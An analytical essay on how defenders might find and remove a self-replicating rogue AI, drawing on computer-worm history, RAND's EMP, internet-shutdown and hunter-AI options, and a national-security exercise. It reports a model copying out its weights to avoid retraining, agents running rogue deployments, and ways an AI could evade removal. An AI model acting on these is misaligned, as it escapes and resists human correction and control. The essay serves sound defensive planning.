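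Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies, and defenders have a 99% chance of removing each one. They would expect to remove 990, but if the removals are independent, their chance of removing all 1,000 is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%. To have a 95% chance of removing them all, they would need to reduce the chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 20,000.

Assuming independence may make this look somewhat worse than it is. The copies would have a lot in common, so a method that found one would probably find many others. In the extreme case, where a method finds either all the copies or none, a 99% success rate gives a 99% chance of removing everything. The real chance would fall somewhere between that and the lower figure for independent copies, and an AI that varied its copies would bring it closer to the lower figure. Palisade's agents set up each copy a little differently, with no apparent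 intention to hide.

Ten surviving copies matter mainly because they can multiply. If the number of copies grows by 50% a day and defenders remove a fraction *r* of them each day, then

copies tomorrow = copies today × 1.5 × (1 − *r*).

The number falls only if *r* is more than one third. Starting from 1,000 copies, small differences in *r* have enormous effects.

| Removed each day | Daily change | Copies after 30 days |
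|---|---|---|
| 20% | +20% | About 237,000 |
| 30% | +5% | About 4,300 |
| One third | None | 1,000 |
| 40% | −10% | About 42 |
| 50% | −25% | Probably none |

If defenders removed 990 of the 1,000 copies in one day and then stopped, the remaining ten would grow back to 1,000 in less than 12 days. This is a good reason to keep the defence running after the emergency seems to be over, and a supervising AI is better suited to that than a kill switch.

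The 50% is only an assumption. Anthropic's researchers expect copies on household devices to double every few days. If that means three days, the number grows by 26% a day, and defenders need to remove just over a fifth of the copies daily to stop that growth. Growth would slow as the AI ran out of vulnerable machines. Repairing those machines both removes existing copies and leaves fewer places for new ones.

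Defenders can't remove copies they haven't noticed. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, whereas each of their agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy. Even if the number of copies grew by only 50% a day, which is far slower than that, one copy would become about 58 in ten days. The number of copies when defenders notice may matter more than how well they respond. People have decades of experience trying to catch ordinary malicious software before it spreads.

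### Would a capable AI leave before anyone acted?

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a kill switch would come too late, because an AI smarter than people would hide its plans until it could escape. Its developer might not notice that it had become capable enough to do so. By the time anyone noticed the escape, the AI could be running in the data centre of a government that refused to shut it down, or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

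The argument assumes that the AI would want to leave. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by late 2025, but other researchers have seen models try in special circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus read documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% otherwise. Developers therefore can't assume that an AI has no motive to leave, particularly if they train it to pursue long tasks, because, like Russell's coffee robot, it can't finish a task if it is switched off.

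It also assumes that no earlier, clumsier attempt would warn the developer. If AI improves gradually, some model should be able to attempt an escape before any model can succeed. According to the website, though, companies have dismissed such warnings by saying that the AI was too incompetent or the test too artificial. Those explanations were often true, which makes it dangerously easy to keep using them when they are false. OpenAI did pause some of its work after the July attack, so companies don't ignore every warning. But Air and colleagues report that self-replication no longer delays a release under OpenAI's safety framework, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger one of its stricter levels of protection.

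An AI that escapes also has to avoid being shut down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very robust. According to a passage that Futurism quotes, they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or withstood "a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down".

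The attack on Hugging Face a few months later fits this assessment fairly well, since OpenAI was slow to notice the agents but stopped them within days once it tried. The agents were open about what they were doing, but the website expects that a smarter AI would not be.

METR's assessment concerns agents that a company can investigate, usually on its own computers. It is much less informative about copies elsewhere. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a more pessimistic warning from Palisade that we are rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

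The website's argument is therefore too strong for the models METR examined, which could probably have started unauthorized activity but not kept it going against determined opposition. The argument is more convincing about timing. If a trillion-parameter model can copy itself to another computer in 13 minutes, a company that waits for proof of an escape will probably cut the power too late. To stop such a model, the company would have to use the switch on suspicion and accept some false alarms.

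## Computer worms and the programs sent to remove them

Nobody has much experience hunting down copies of an AI on other people's computers. The closest precedent is ordinary computer worms, which don't use AI. People have fought worms by disconnecting infected computers, patching the flaws the worms use, and occasionally releasing another program to delete them.

| Program | Computers reached | What did most of the work | How long it took |
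|---|---|---|---|
| Creeper (1971) | At most 28 | A counter-program | Not recorded |
| Blaster (2003) | At least 8 million | Patching, with an official removal tool | Unfinished after two years |
| Conficker (2008) | 5–15 million | Disconnection from its author | About three months, with clean-up unfinished after six years |
| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 | Registering a domain name | Less than ten hours, though other versions were still spreading two years later |

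### Creeper and Reaper

Bob Thomas wrote Creeper to show that a program could move between computers on the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. It printed a message daring people to catch it. Ray Tomlinson altered Creeper so that it sometimes copied itself, then wrote Reaper to find and stop the copies.

In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson recalled that Reaper had "the problem of knowing when its job was finished". This was easy to solve because only about 28 computers ran the right operating system. Reaper could keep track of which ones it had visited and reach them all, unless part of the network became disconnected.

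Reaper also had permission to enter the machines, because their operators were collaborators who had installed the software that both programs used to travel. Tomlinson says Creeper caused no problems. Reaper removed every copy of Creeper, but it had a complete list of machines and Creeper didn't resist. When the interviewer asked about a modern Reaper for malicious software, Tomlinson thought about it for "about 45 seconds" and doubted that it was practical.

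### Blaster and Welchia

Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows in mid-July 2003, but many computers still lacked it when the Blaster worm began exploiting the flaw on 11 August. A week later, somebody released Welchia, a worm that got in through the same flaw, tried to delete Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer.

Most US federal agencies avoided serious disruption from Blaster, according to Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), but Welchia cut some of them off from the internet. The Navy's antivirus software blocked Blaster but did not recognise Welchia, which generated so much traffic that web services on 50,000 of the Navy's PCs nearly stopped. The Navy had held back the patch to test it, because earlier patches had caused trouble. Captain Chris Christopher told Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) that it would have been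 nice to install the patch two days earlier. Antivirus software that recognised Welchia arrived on a Monday night, and the Navy had contained the worm by Wednesday morning.

OODA Loop reported that Welchia also got into Air Canada's network. Redmond Channel Partner's *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (2003) reported that the worm made some machines unstable and weakened the security of every machine it entered by installing a file-transfer server. In *Re*, a 2003 reply on a security mailing list, Weaver called the Navy's experience the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

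Welchia didn't remove every copy of Blaster either. Microsoft released its own removal tool five months after Blaster appeared, and Virus Bulletin's *Waiting, reflecting and removing* (2004) counted 1.4 million downloads in the first few hours. Microsoft then found Blaster on more than 16 million systems that connected to its update service, according to TechSpot's *Blaster worm could have infected over 8 million PCs*. About 8 million of them accepted the patch. Welchia had either missed these machines or failed to protect them.

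The official tool did much the same work as Welchia. But it arrived through an update service that owners already used, so it didn't have to search the network for machines or break into them. A supervising AI with the owners' permission would have the same advantage.

The removal tool did not eliminate Blaster. In December 2005, Microsoft was still removing about 500 copies a day, down from 800 a few months earlier. Some owners had reinstalled Windows from their original discs, which brought the old flaw back. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) quotes a Microsoft manager who said that some computers would never get an update and would be "eternal carriers".

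### Conficker

Microsoft patched another Windows flaw on 23 October 2008, and Conficker appeared on 21 November. It joined the computers it infected into a botnet, a network of machines that somebody else controls. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study based on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm, puts the number of infected machines at more than 5 million. The highest estimate was 15 million.

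Every day, each infected computer generated 250 domain names (website addresses) and checked them for instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of these names to control the botnet. But researchers worked out how the worm generated them, so they could predict the names and register them first. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed a working group to do this. When they announced it on 12 February 2009, less than three months after the worm appeared, they had taken every name for the next ten days.

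The author responded quickly. Four days after the announcement, researchers identified a version that could receive updates without the domain names. By early March, they had found another that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to get those countries' registries to cooperate, and most did.

With the longer list, each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so if the defenders missed one, only about 1% of the computers running the new version would contact it that day. Missing one of the original 250 names could expose nearly all the machines that used that list. Through human error, the group did miss two or three of the original names in March, and nearly a million computers in all moved to the new version. Computers running the new version could also pass updates directly to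 one another.

In April, the worm's author used this route to install fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), a study of the clean-up, reports that close to a million people paid $50–100 for it. Most of the people the Rendon Group interviewed thought disconnection had still prevented anything much worse. But disconnection may not have been the only reason, since the publicity might have frightened the worm's author away, and the author didn't seem to be trying very hard.

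The disconnection also had to continue for as long as infected machines remained. *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, describes nearly a year of containment. Working group members complained of burnout, and some countries stopped blocking the newer version's names.

Clean-up went far worse, and members of the group called it an "absolute failure". Conficker blocked Windows updates and security websites on the machines it infected, and early versions could reinfect a cleaned machine from a USB stick. Dark Reading's *Microsoft* (2012) reported 1.7 million infected Windows machines at the end of 2011, and Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million after six years. The worm still caused more than 2.5 million infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*.

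Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that, after peaking, the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by a median of 37% per year. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to fall to one. Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn their customers, but the centres made no visible difference. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so people may have done more to remove it by replacing their computers than by cleaning them.

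### WannaCry

WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded $300 to restore them. It began spreading at about 8:00 UTC on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Britain's National Health Service declared a major incident that afternoon.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, got a copy of the WannaCry worm and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered domain name. He registered the name to track infections, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) recounts that an employee first told Hutchins that registering the name had caused the worm to encrypt everyone's files, but when he tested it, he found that the worm stopped if it could reach the domain and attacked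 if it couldn't.

Hutchins had used a kill switch without knowing it. The worm's creators may have wanted a way to stop it, but Hutchins thinks the switch was a clumsy attempt to keep researchers from studying the worm. Researchers often run malicious programs in a sandbox that responds as if every website exists. The worm was meant to shut down if a domain that nobody owned appeared to answer, because that would indicate a sandbox. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, also considers this the more likely explanation.

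Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that somebody was bound to register the domain name, because researchers routinely do this. So the rescue wasn't pure luck, but it depended on a mistake by the worm's creators.

The switch could also make disconnecting from the internet counterproductive. If a hospital cut its internet connection but left its internal network running, WannaCry could no longer reach the domain that stopped it and could keep spreading inside. Staff also had to isolate the computers from each other or patch them.

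Hutchins warned that the domain stopped only one version and that people still needed to install the patch, which Microsoft had released two months before the attack. A version that ignored the domain appeared on 14 May. The next day, Check Point Research announced in *WannaCry* (2017) that it had found a version that used a different domain and had registered that one too.

Mackenzie's team later examined more than 2,700 altered versions of WannaCry. All of them bypassed the kill switch, but their encryption code was broken, so they spread without encrypting files. Sophos blocked 4.3 million attempts to infect its customers in August 2019 alone. The original WannaCry skips any machine that already has a broken version, which makes the broken versions a sort of accidental counter-worm. Mackenzie warns against relying on this, because an infected machine lacks the patch and is probably open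 to many other attacks.

The original WannaCry worm was still active more than two years after the outbreak, so somebody still had to keep the kill-switch domain online. Jamie Hankins, who helped Hutchins register the domain, said the switch had prevented about 60 million ransomware attacks in June 2019.

### Why an AI could be easier to remove

Conficker went unnoticed on many PCs because it used very little of their processing power and bandwidth. A language model can't easily go unnoticed this way, because its weights are thousands of times larger than a typical worm.

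A rogue AI's need for powerful chips also limits where it can go. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the machines Conficker infected could run a certain model. The AI would have had 5,000–15,000 machines to hide on instead of millions, and investigators could realistically contact that many owners. Those owners would also tend to be companies with technical staff, whereas most of the machines Conficker infected were on the networks of consumer internet providers.

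People would probably also try harder to remove a dangerous AI than they did to remove Conficker. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its author had lost control of it. Two North American providers told the researchers that they did warn customers, but that some repeatedly ignored the warnings. In an emergency, a provider could disconnect such customers, so a clean-up could be faster than Conficker's, which was very slow.

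Small models weaken this argument. The household devices in Anthropic's experiments are much like the forgotten PCs on which Blaster and Conficker persisted, because their owners rarely check them.

### Why an AI could be harder to remove

None of these worms could change its own plans. WannaCry's original file was the same on every machine and shut down whenever its switch was triggered, which made it easy to recognise and stop. Conficker changed only when its author rewrote it, which took four days for the first response to the working group and about three weeks for the more serious one. A capable AI could study the defence and change its methods immediately, and each of its copies could try something different.

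Patching would also be less decisive. Blaster, Conficker and WannaCry all exploited flaws that Microsoft had patched 26 days, 29 days and about two months earlier, respectively. Closing one way into a computer won't stop the spread of an AI that can find others. Conficker is a small-scale example. Its second version also began spreading by guessing weak passwords and through USB sticks, which the patch didn't prevent.

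The most successful defence against Conficker was to cut the botnet off from its author's instructions, without which it did little except spread. That defence might not work at all against a rogue AI. A copy with its own weights needs no outside instructions, so it could still act after being cut off from its makers or from other copies. If the copies still depend on a model in a known data centre, though, disconnection should work better than it did in 2009, because the operator would have one site to shut off instead of up to 50,000 new domain names a day.

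Speed is another reason for pessimism. In May 2009, the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was infecting 50,000 machines a day, at most 1% of the number already infected. Defenders had to clean about 1% of the infected machines a day just to stop the worm from growing. The number of infected machines didn't start to fall in most countries until around the end of 2010. If AI copies doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove about 20 times as large a share each day.

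An AI can't yet easily combine all these advantages, because the small models that would be hardest to find are still worse than large ones at breaking into new machines.

### Would an AI make a better Welchia?

An AI sent to stop another AI could avoid some of Welchia's mistakes by limiting its own traffic, checking whether a network was already overloaded, and leaving alone any machine whose owner had a patch ready. Welchia did none of this, so its failure doesn't prove that every counter-program would fail.

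Even a smarter program would have caused some of the same trouble. Welchia entered computers without permission, and their owners had to treat it as an attack because they couldn't know what else it would do. They would have even more reason to distrust an AI that arrived the same way. If the AI brought its own weights, it would also put far more data on the network than Welchia did and take up the same scarce chips as the AI it was sent to stop.

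Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry by registering a domain name, seems unconvinced by the idea of using AI against AI. In September 2026 he published a post on MalwareTech titled "Machine Speed is a lie: stop trying to fight AI with AI".

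## RAND's three options against an AI spread across the world

Vermeer's November 2025 RAND paper considers an AI that, unlike Conficker, would be too dangerous to tolerate for years. In the paper's scenario, the AI has spread around the world or soon will, controls important systems, and can keep running without human maintenance, and the US government has concluded that a catastrophe is imminent.

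Vermeer examined only responses that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. He left out cutting power to individual data centres, which is too local, and bombing them, which would be hard to do on a global scale. That left three options. Two are enormous kill switches: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, and shutting down the internet. The third is to release an AI to fight the rogue one, as LeCun proposed.

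| Option | What it would take | Who would have to agree | What could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | About 150 nuclear explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | The US president | Shielded or unplugged equipment, and anything outside the area |
| Internet shutdown | Control of nearly all the largest networks, or of the 12 organisations at the top of the naming system | Companies and governments in several countries | Every copy that has its own weights and chips |
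| Tool AI | A program that can get into the same computers as the rogue AI and beat it there | Unclear | Copies it can't find, reach or defeat |

### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground releases radiation that knocks electrons out of the air below. The moving electrons create an electromagnetic pulse, which produces a voltage in any wire it passes. The pulse has a very fast part, a part that resembles lightning, and a slow part that can damage long power lines. Vermeer focuses mainly on the fast part because it can destroy small electronics. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would produce about 500 volts in a wire only one centimetre long.

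A bigger bomb wouldn't make the pulse much stronger, because the pulse's strength levels off at about that peak. To produce the peak, the warhead has to explode less than 100 km up. A higher explosion would reach more ground, but with a weaker pulse. One explosion below 100 km would affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland.

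Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and covering all of it about 1,500. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the air needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. An AI that detected the first explosion could use that time to protect its other copies.

Buildings can block much of the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding weakens it tenfold, so the one-centimetre wire would pick up only 50 volts. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Large data centres would be the main targets, but they may be among the best-shielded buildings. A copy of the weights on an unplugged disk would also have a fairly good chance of surviving, since devices with short wires are less vulnerable. The pulse might therefore do more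 damage to the electricity grid than to the AI's chips. Losing the grid would eventually disrupt the AI, but some data centres have run on backup power for days, and hospitals also depend on the grid.

The only way to find out how much modern equipment would survive an electromagnetic pulse is to set one off. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* describes Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962, which knocked out streetlights and telephones in Hawaii. The test showed that a pulse can disable equipment on the ground, but the electronics of 1962 had little in common with those in a modern data centre.

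The president could legally order the explosions without anyone else's consent, which is the option's main attraction. But other countries would see the United States using nuclear weapons to cripple their infrastructure, and those with nuclear weapons might use them in response. Washington could explain its intentions first, but that would take time, and any government that didn't believe the explanation would have been warned of the attack.

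Vermeer lists four conditions for success but doesn't estimate how likely it is: the pulse does enough damage, enough suitable weapons and delivery vehicles are available, the attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back, and nobody retaliates on a large scale. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%.

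He concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, which seems too mild. If people know where the copies are, they can cut the power there without using nuclear weapons. Otherwise, they would have to hit most of the inhabited world, including the computers and power stations they would need if any copies survived.

### Turning off the internet

A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it: disrupting the system that routes traffic, disrupting the system that translates website names into IP addresses, and disconnecting cables.

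The internet consists of many separate networks that tell each other which addresses they can reach, using the Border Gateway Protocol. If all the largest networks withdrew this information at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Smaller failures of this kind have happened by accident, including Facebook's huge outage in 2021, which Vox attributes to a routing error.

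A deliberate shutdown would require the United States to control nearly all of the largest networks at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also treat the shutdown as a fault and start to reverse it. Even if the shutdown succeeded, a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.

Of the three methods, turning off the naming system is the one the United States could most easily carry out, but it would hurt people much more than the AI. The system translates names, such as a company's web address, into the numerical addresses that computers use. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But nearly 2,000 machines around the world share the work of those servers, and other computers store earlier answers, so most names would keep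 working for about a day after a shutdown. An AI could also keep a list of numerical addresses and ignore the names.

Disconnecting cables would be harder for an AI to get around. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and more than 600 are in use or planned. Networks also connect to each other at more than 1,000 exchange points. A few of these carry a very large share of the traffic, and Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and companies' private cables would still work.

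A partial shutdown would still slow down copying, which could do a lot to contain a large model. If it cut an AI's connection from 1 gigabit per second to a hundredth of that, sending a trillion-parameter model would take more than nine days instead of 2.2 hours, and sending a 27-billion-parameter model would take six hours instead of less than four minutes. But the shutdown might barely affect coordination among existing copies, because a short written instruction would still take only about a thousandth of a second to send.

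Even a complete shutdown would leave those copies running. A copy with its own weights and chips could still operate the machines on its local network, possibly including a factory's robots, and try to persuade the people in the building.

People would then have to find and delete the copies without the internet, while coping with disruption to banks, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of power and water companies. If they missed one copy, it could start spreading again when the internet came back. The internet would therefore have to stay off until the search was finished, even though the shutdown would slow the search.

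### Releasing another program

The third option is tool AI, and Vermeer distinguishes two kinds. Digital vermin, an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and run useless calculations on each one, leaving the rogue AI with less compute. They would resemble the programs that criminals use to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Hunter/killer AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

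Vermin wouldn't need to recognise the rogue AI, so it couldn't escape them by disguising itself. But they would have to take up most of each machine's memory. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 27 GB, so on a chip with 80 GB the vermin would have to occupy more than 53 GB to keep the model from loading. If the rogue AI had arrived first, the vermin might only slow it down. The computer's owner, possibly a hospital, would also lose the memory they occupied.

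Vermin would also have to rewrite themselves to keep up with a capable opponent, which is hard to reconcile with the restrictions meant to make tool AI easier to trust. A program that spreads, changes and takes over computers without permission has much of what makes a rogue AI dangerous, even if it isn't clever.

Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis. He considers this optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use the switch, much as Hutchins stopped WannaCry with a switch its creators had built in. Leaving the switch out would avoid that risk, but then people couldn't turn the vermin off either.

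A hunter/killer AI would do less harm to bystanders, provided that it deleted the right files. But it has the harder job, because it must recognise and defeat each copy. The rogue AI could also keep the hunter out of a machine by patching the security flaw it had used to get in, as Welchia did. A guardrail AI could watch the hunter for signs of disobedience, though this might add to the constraints that Vermeer fears could make the hunter lose.

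Vox compares a tool AI sent to hunt a rogue AI with the cane toads that Australians introduced in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles and killed many other animals. The rogue AI might also take control of the tool AI, which would give it a second program designed to break into computers.

Whether this risk is worth taking depends on how likely people are to remove the rogue AI without help. Suppose they have a 5% chance, and a hunter would raise that to 30% but has an independent 50% chance of becoming just as dangerous. Releasing the hunter would then triple the chance of ending up with neither problem, from 5% to 15%. If people already had a 50% chance and a hunter with the same risk raised it to 80%, releasing it would lower the chance of ending up with neither problem from 50% to 40%.

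It isn't clear who could order a hunter's release. Baldoni (2026) argues in *Fighting AI with AI* that governments need to work with companies to contain AI-powered cyber threats, and that the United States is only starting to define how. A hunter would also have to enter computers in other countries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that responding to an AI entrenched around the world requires either coordinating internationally or violating other nations' sovereignty. A government that found an American hunter in its power stations' computers would have good reason to call it an attack.

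Vermeer considers tool AI relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. He suggests using tool AI first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and the pulse as a last resort. But once the internet was off, the tool AI could hardly reach new machines or receive updates, and a pulse could destroy the data centres meant to give it more compute than the rogue AI.

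### An exercise in which nobody knew who was attacking

All three options assume that the government already knows it is fighting a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the players had to act without knowing this. RAND ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

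The session began with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players discussed what to recommend, then the scenario moved forward a week and they learned that AI agents were responsible. Nobody controlled the agents or knew their goals, and the agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

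In the first half, the players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

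The United States couldn't both mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation. Choosing wrongly could start a war with a country that had done nothing, or give an attacker access to American defence plans. The players therefore couldn't settle on a decisive response until they knew who the attacker was. A rogue AI that understood this could try to make its attacks look like the work of a government.

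Waiting for certainty is also dangerous. If the number of copies of the AI doubled every three days, it would grow about fivefold in the week that passed in the exercise. In the real attack of July 2026, OpenAI's message that its own agents were responsible came about nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI had the agents' records, but if the agents had been running on stolen computers, no company might have been able to recognise them.

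The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. This is a strong practical argument for kill switches at individual sites, because an official can use one without first deciding whether the attacker is a machine or a government. None of Vermeer's three options has that advantage. If the attacker turned out to be a hostile state, a nuclear pulse would mean the United States had started a nuclear war by mistake.

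After learning that the attacker was an AI, the players wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far. In one session, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised ordinary communications, so they would need a separate system to organise a response.

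The players also didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors to decide what to unplug first. They wanted switches that could stop particular kinds of robot or vehicle without stopping all of them, and some suggested building these switches physically into the machines. Players in all four sessions wanted a way to talk to China about rogue AI to be in place before any crisis.

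The exercise is better evidence about how officials might make decisions than about what an AI could do, because Smith and colleagues wrote a scenario in which the AI had already spread. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same session. Most of the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises exercises of this type, although his target is the ones that AI companies run. He argues that people warning about cyberattacks have said for thirty years that catastrophe is inevitable, that the public will panic, and that Washington will act only afterwards. Some of this applies to RAND, since Smith and colleagues expect AI policy to develop mainly through crises, and players in two sessions discussed how the public would react. But an exercise can expose a missing plan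 even if the attack it imagines is unlikely.

### Is RAND too gloomy or too hopeful?

Vermeer told Vox that against a malevolent AI spread around the world, "we have only bad options left to us". He thinks an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction is improbable, but a loss of control is likely enough to justify preparing for it.

Nate Soares told Vox that he broadly agreed with the conclusions but was more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check, the option Vermeer rates highest. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), an uncontrolled AI that can copy itself and secure its own compute is unlikely to respond to threats of sanctions, legal penalties or military force the way a government would.

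*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an online essay, reports a more optimistic view from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that if people solve alignment, aligned AIs could fight just as hard for control as rogue ones, so the outcome would depend on how many there were on each side. The essay objects that this assumes people control a perfectly aligned AI whose own creations won't go rogue. A hunter AI that copied or rewrote itself would run that risk.

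Security experts interviewed for CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) think familiar security measures and policies can largely control the threat from AI hacking. This is reasonable advice for preventing an AI from spreading, and Vermeer also considers prevention the most important response. It is much less reassuring about an AI that has already spread, because people have known about these measures for decades and have still not fully removed Conficker.

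A better reason to think the paper too gloomy is that nothing like Vermeer's scenario has happened. *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay on the attack on Hugging Face, calls OpenAI's agents rogue but not "sovereign", because they didn't copy their weights or try to obtain their own compute. The most capable models are also so large that it would currently be hard for them to hide all over the world.

Vermeer's conclusion also depends on his decision to consider only what one country could do quickly and alone. If an AI were running in data centres in ten countries, the best response might be for all ten governments to turn them off at an agreed time, but his requirement excludes that plan. His paper doesn't show that it would fail. He says that if governments coordinated before a crisis, they would have other options, including many local responses that do less damage.

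Another possibility is to make infrastructure so secure that a rogue AI can do little harm even if nobody can remove it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* responds to a different RAND paper, which is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. The reply points out that success would also protect people from open-weight models and from criminals and hostile governments using AI. The goal is very attractive, but the reply is less optimistic than the RAND paper.

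### A plan with smaller steps

The most detailed later treatment of these options is *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper, published in May 2026. Against an AI that deliberately resists control, he proposes measures in three classes of increasing severity:

- **Class 0:** closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, and releasing an AI to counter the rogue one
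- **Class 1:** dividing or shutting down networks, and denying the AI compute
- **Class 2:** shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity and factories, even at catastrophic cost

Gruetzemacher puts a countermeasure AI among the mildest measures, whereas Vermeer considers one only for an extreme emergency. A countermeasure AI used early would have fewer copies of the rogue AI to find. But in an incident that people could probably handle by other means, the risk of losing control of the countermeasure AI matters more, as in the example where it lowered the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 40%. Early use would be easier to justify if the countermeasure AI stayed on networks whose owners had agreed to let it in.

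Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing the AI from eliminating it. People would first deny it the computers, networks and power it needs, and restore them only after removing the threat, since restoring them earlier would undo the containment. He warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart them once the restrictions ended. An internet shutdown would therefore be only the first step, and nobody could say in advance how long the shutdown would last.

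For that reason, he wants governments to prepare for the damage their emergency measures would cause, for instance by securing supplies of food and medicine. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew that people could get through it. He also recommends ways for people to shut down energy infrastructure quickly by hand, which would extend the idea of a physically separate switch from a single data centre to the power supply.

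An AI might know about such plans in advance. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that developers train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour and on public discussions of how to counter it. Advance knowledge matters a good deal for a hunter/killer AI, which a prepared opponent could study and learn to evade, but much less for a switch that people work by hand.
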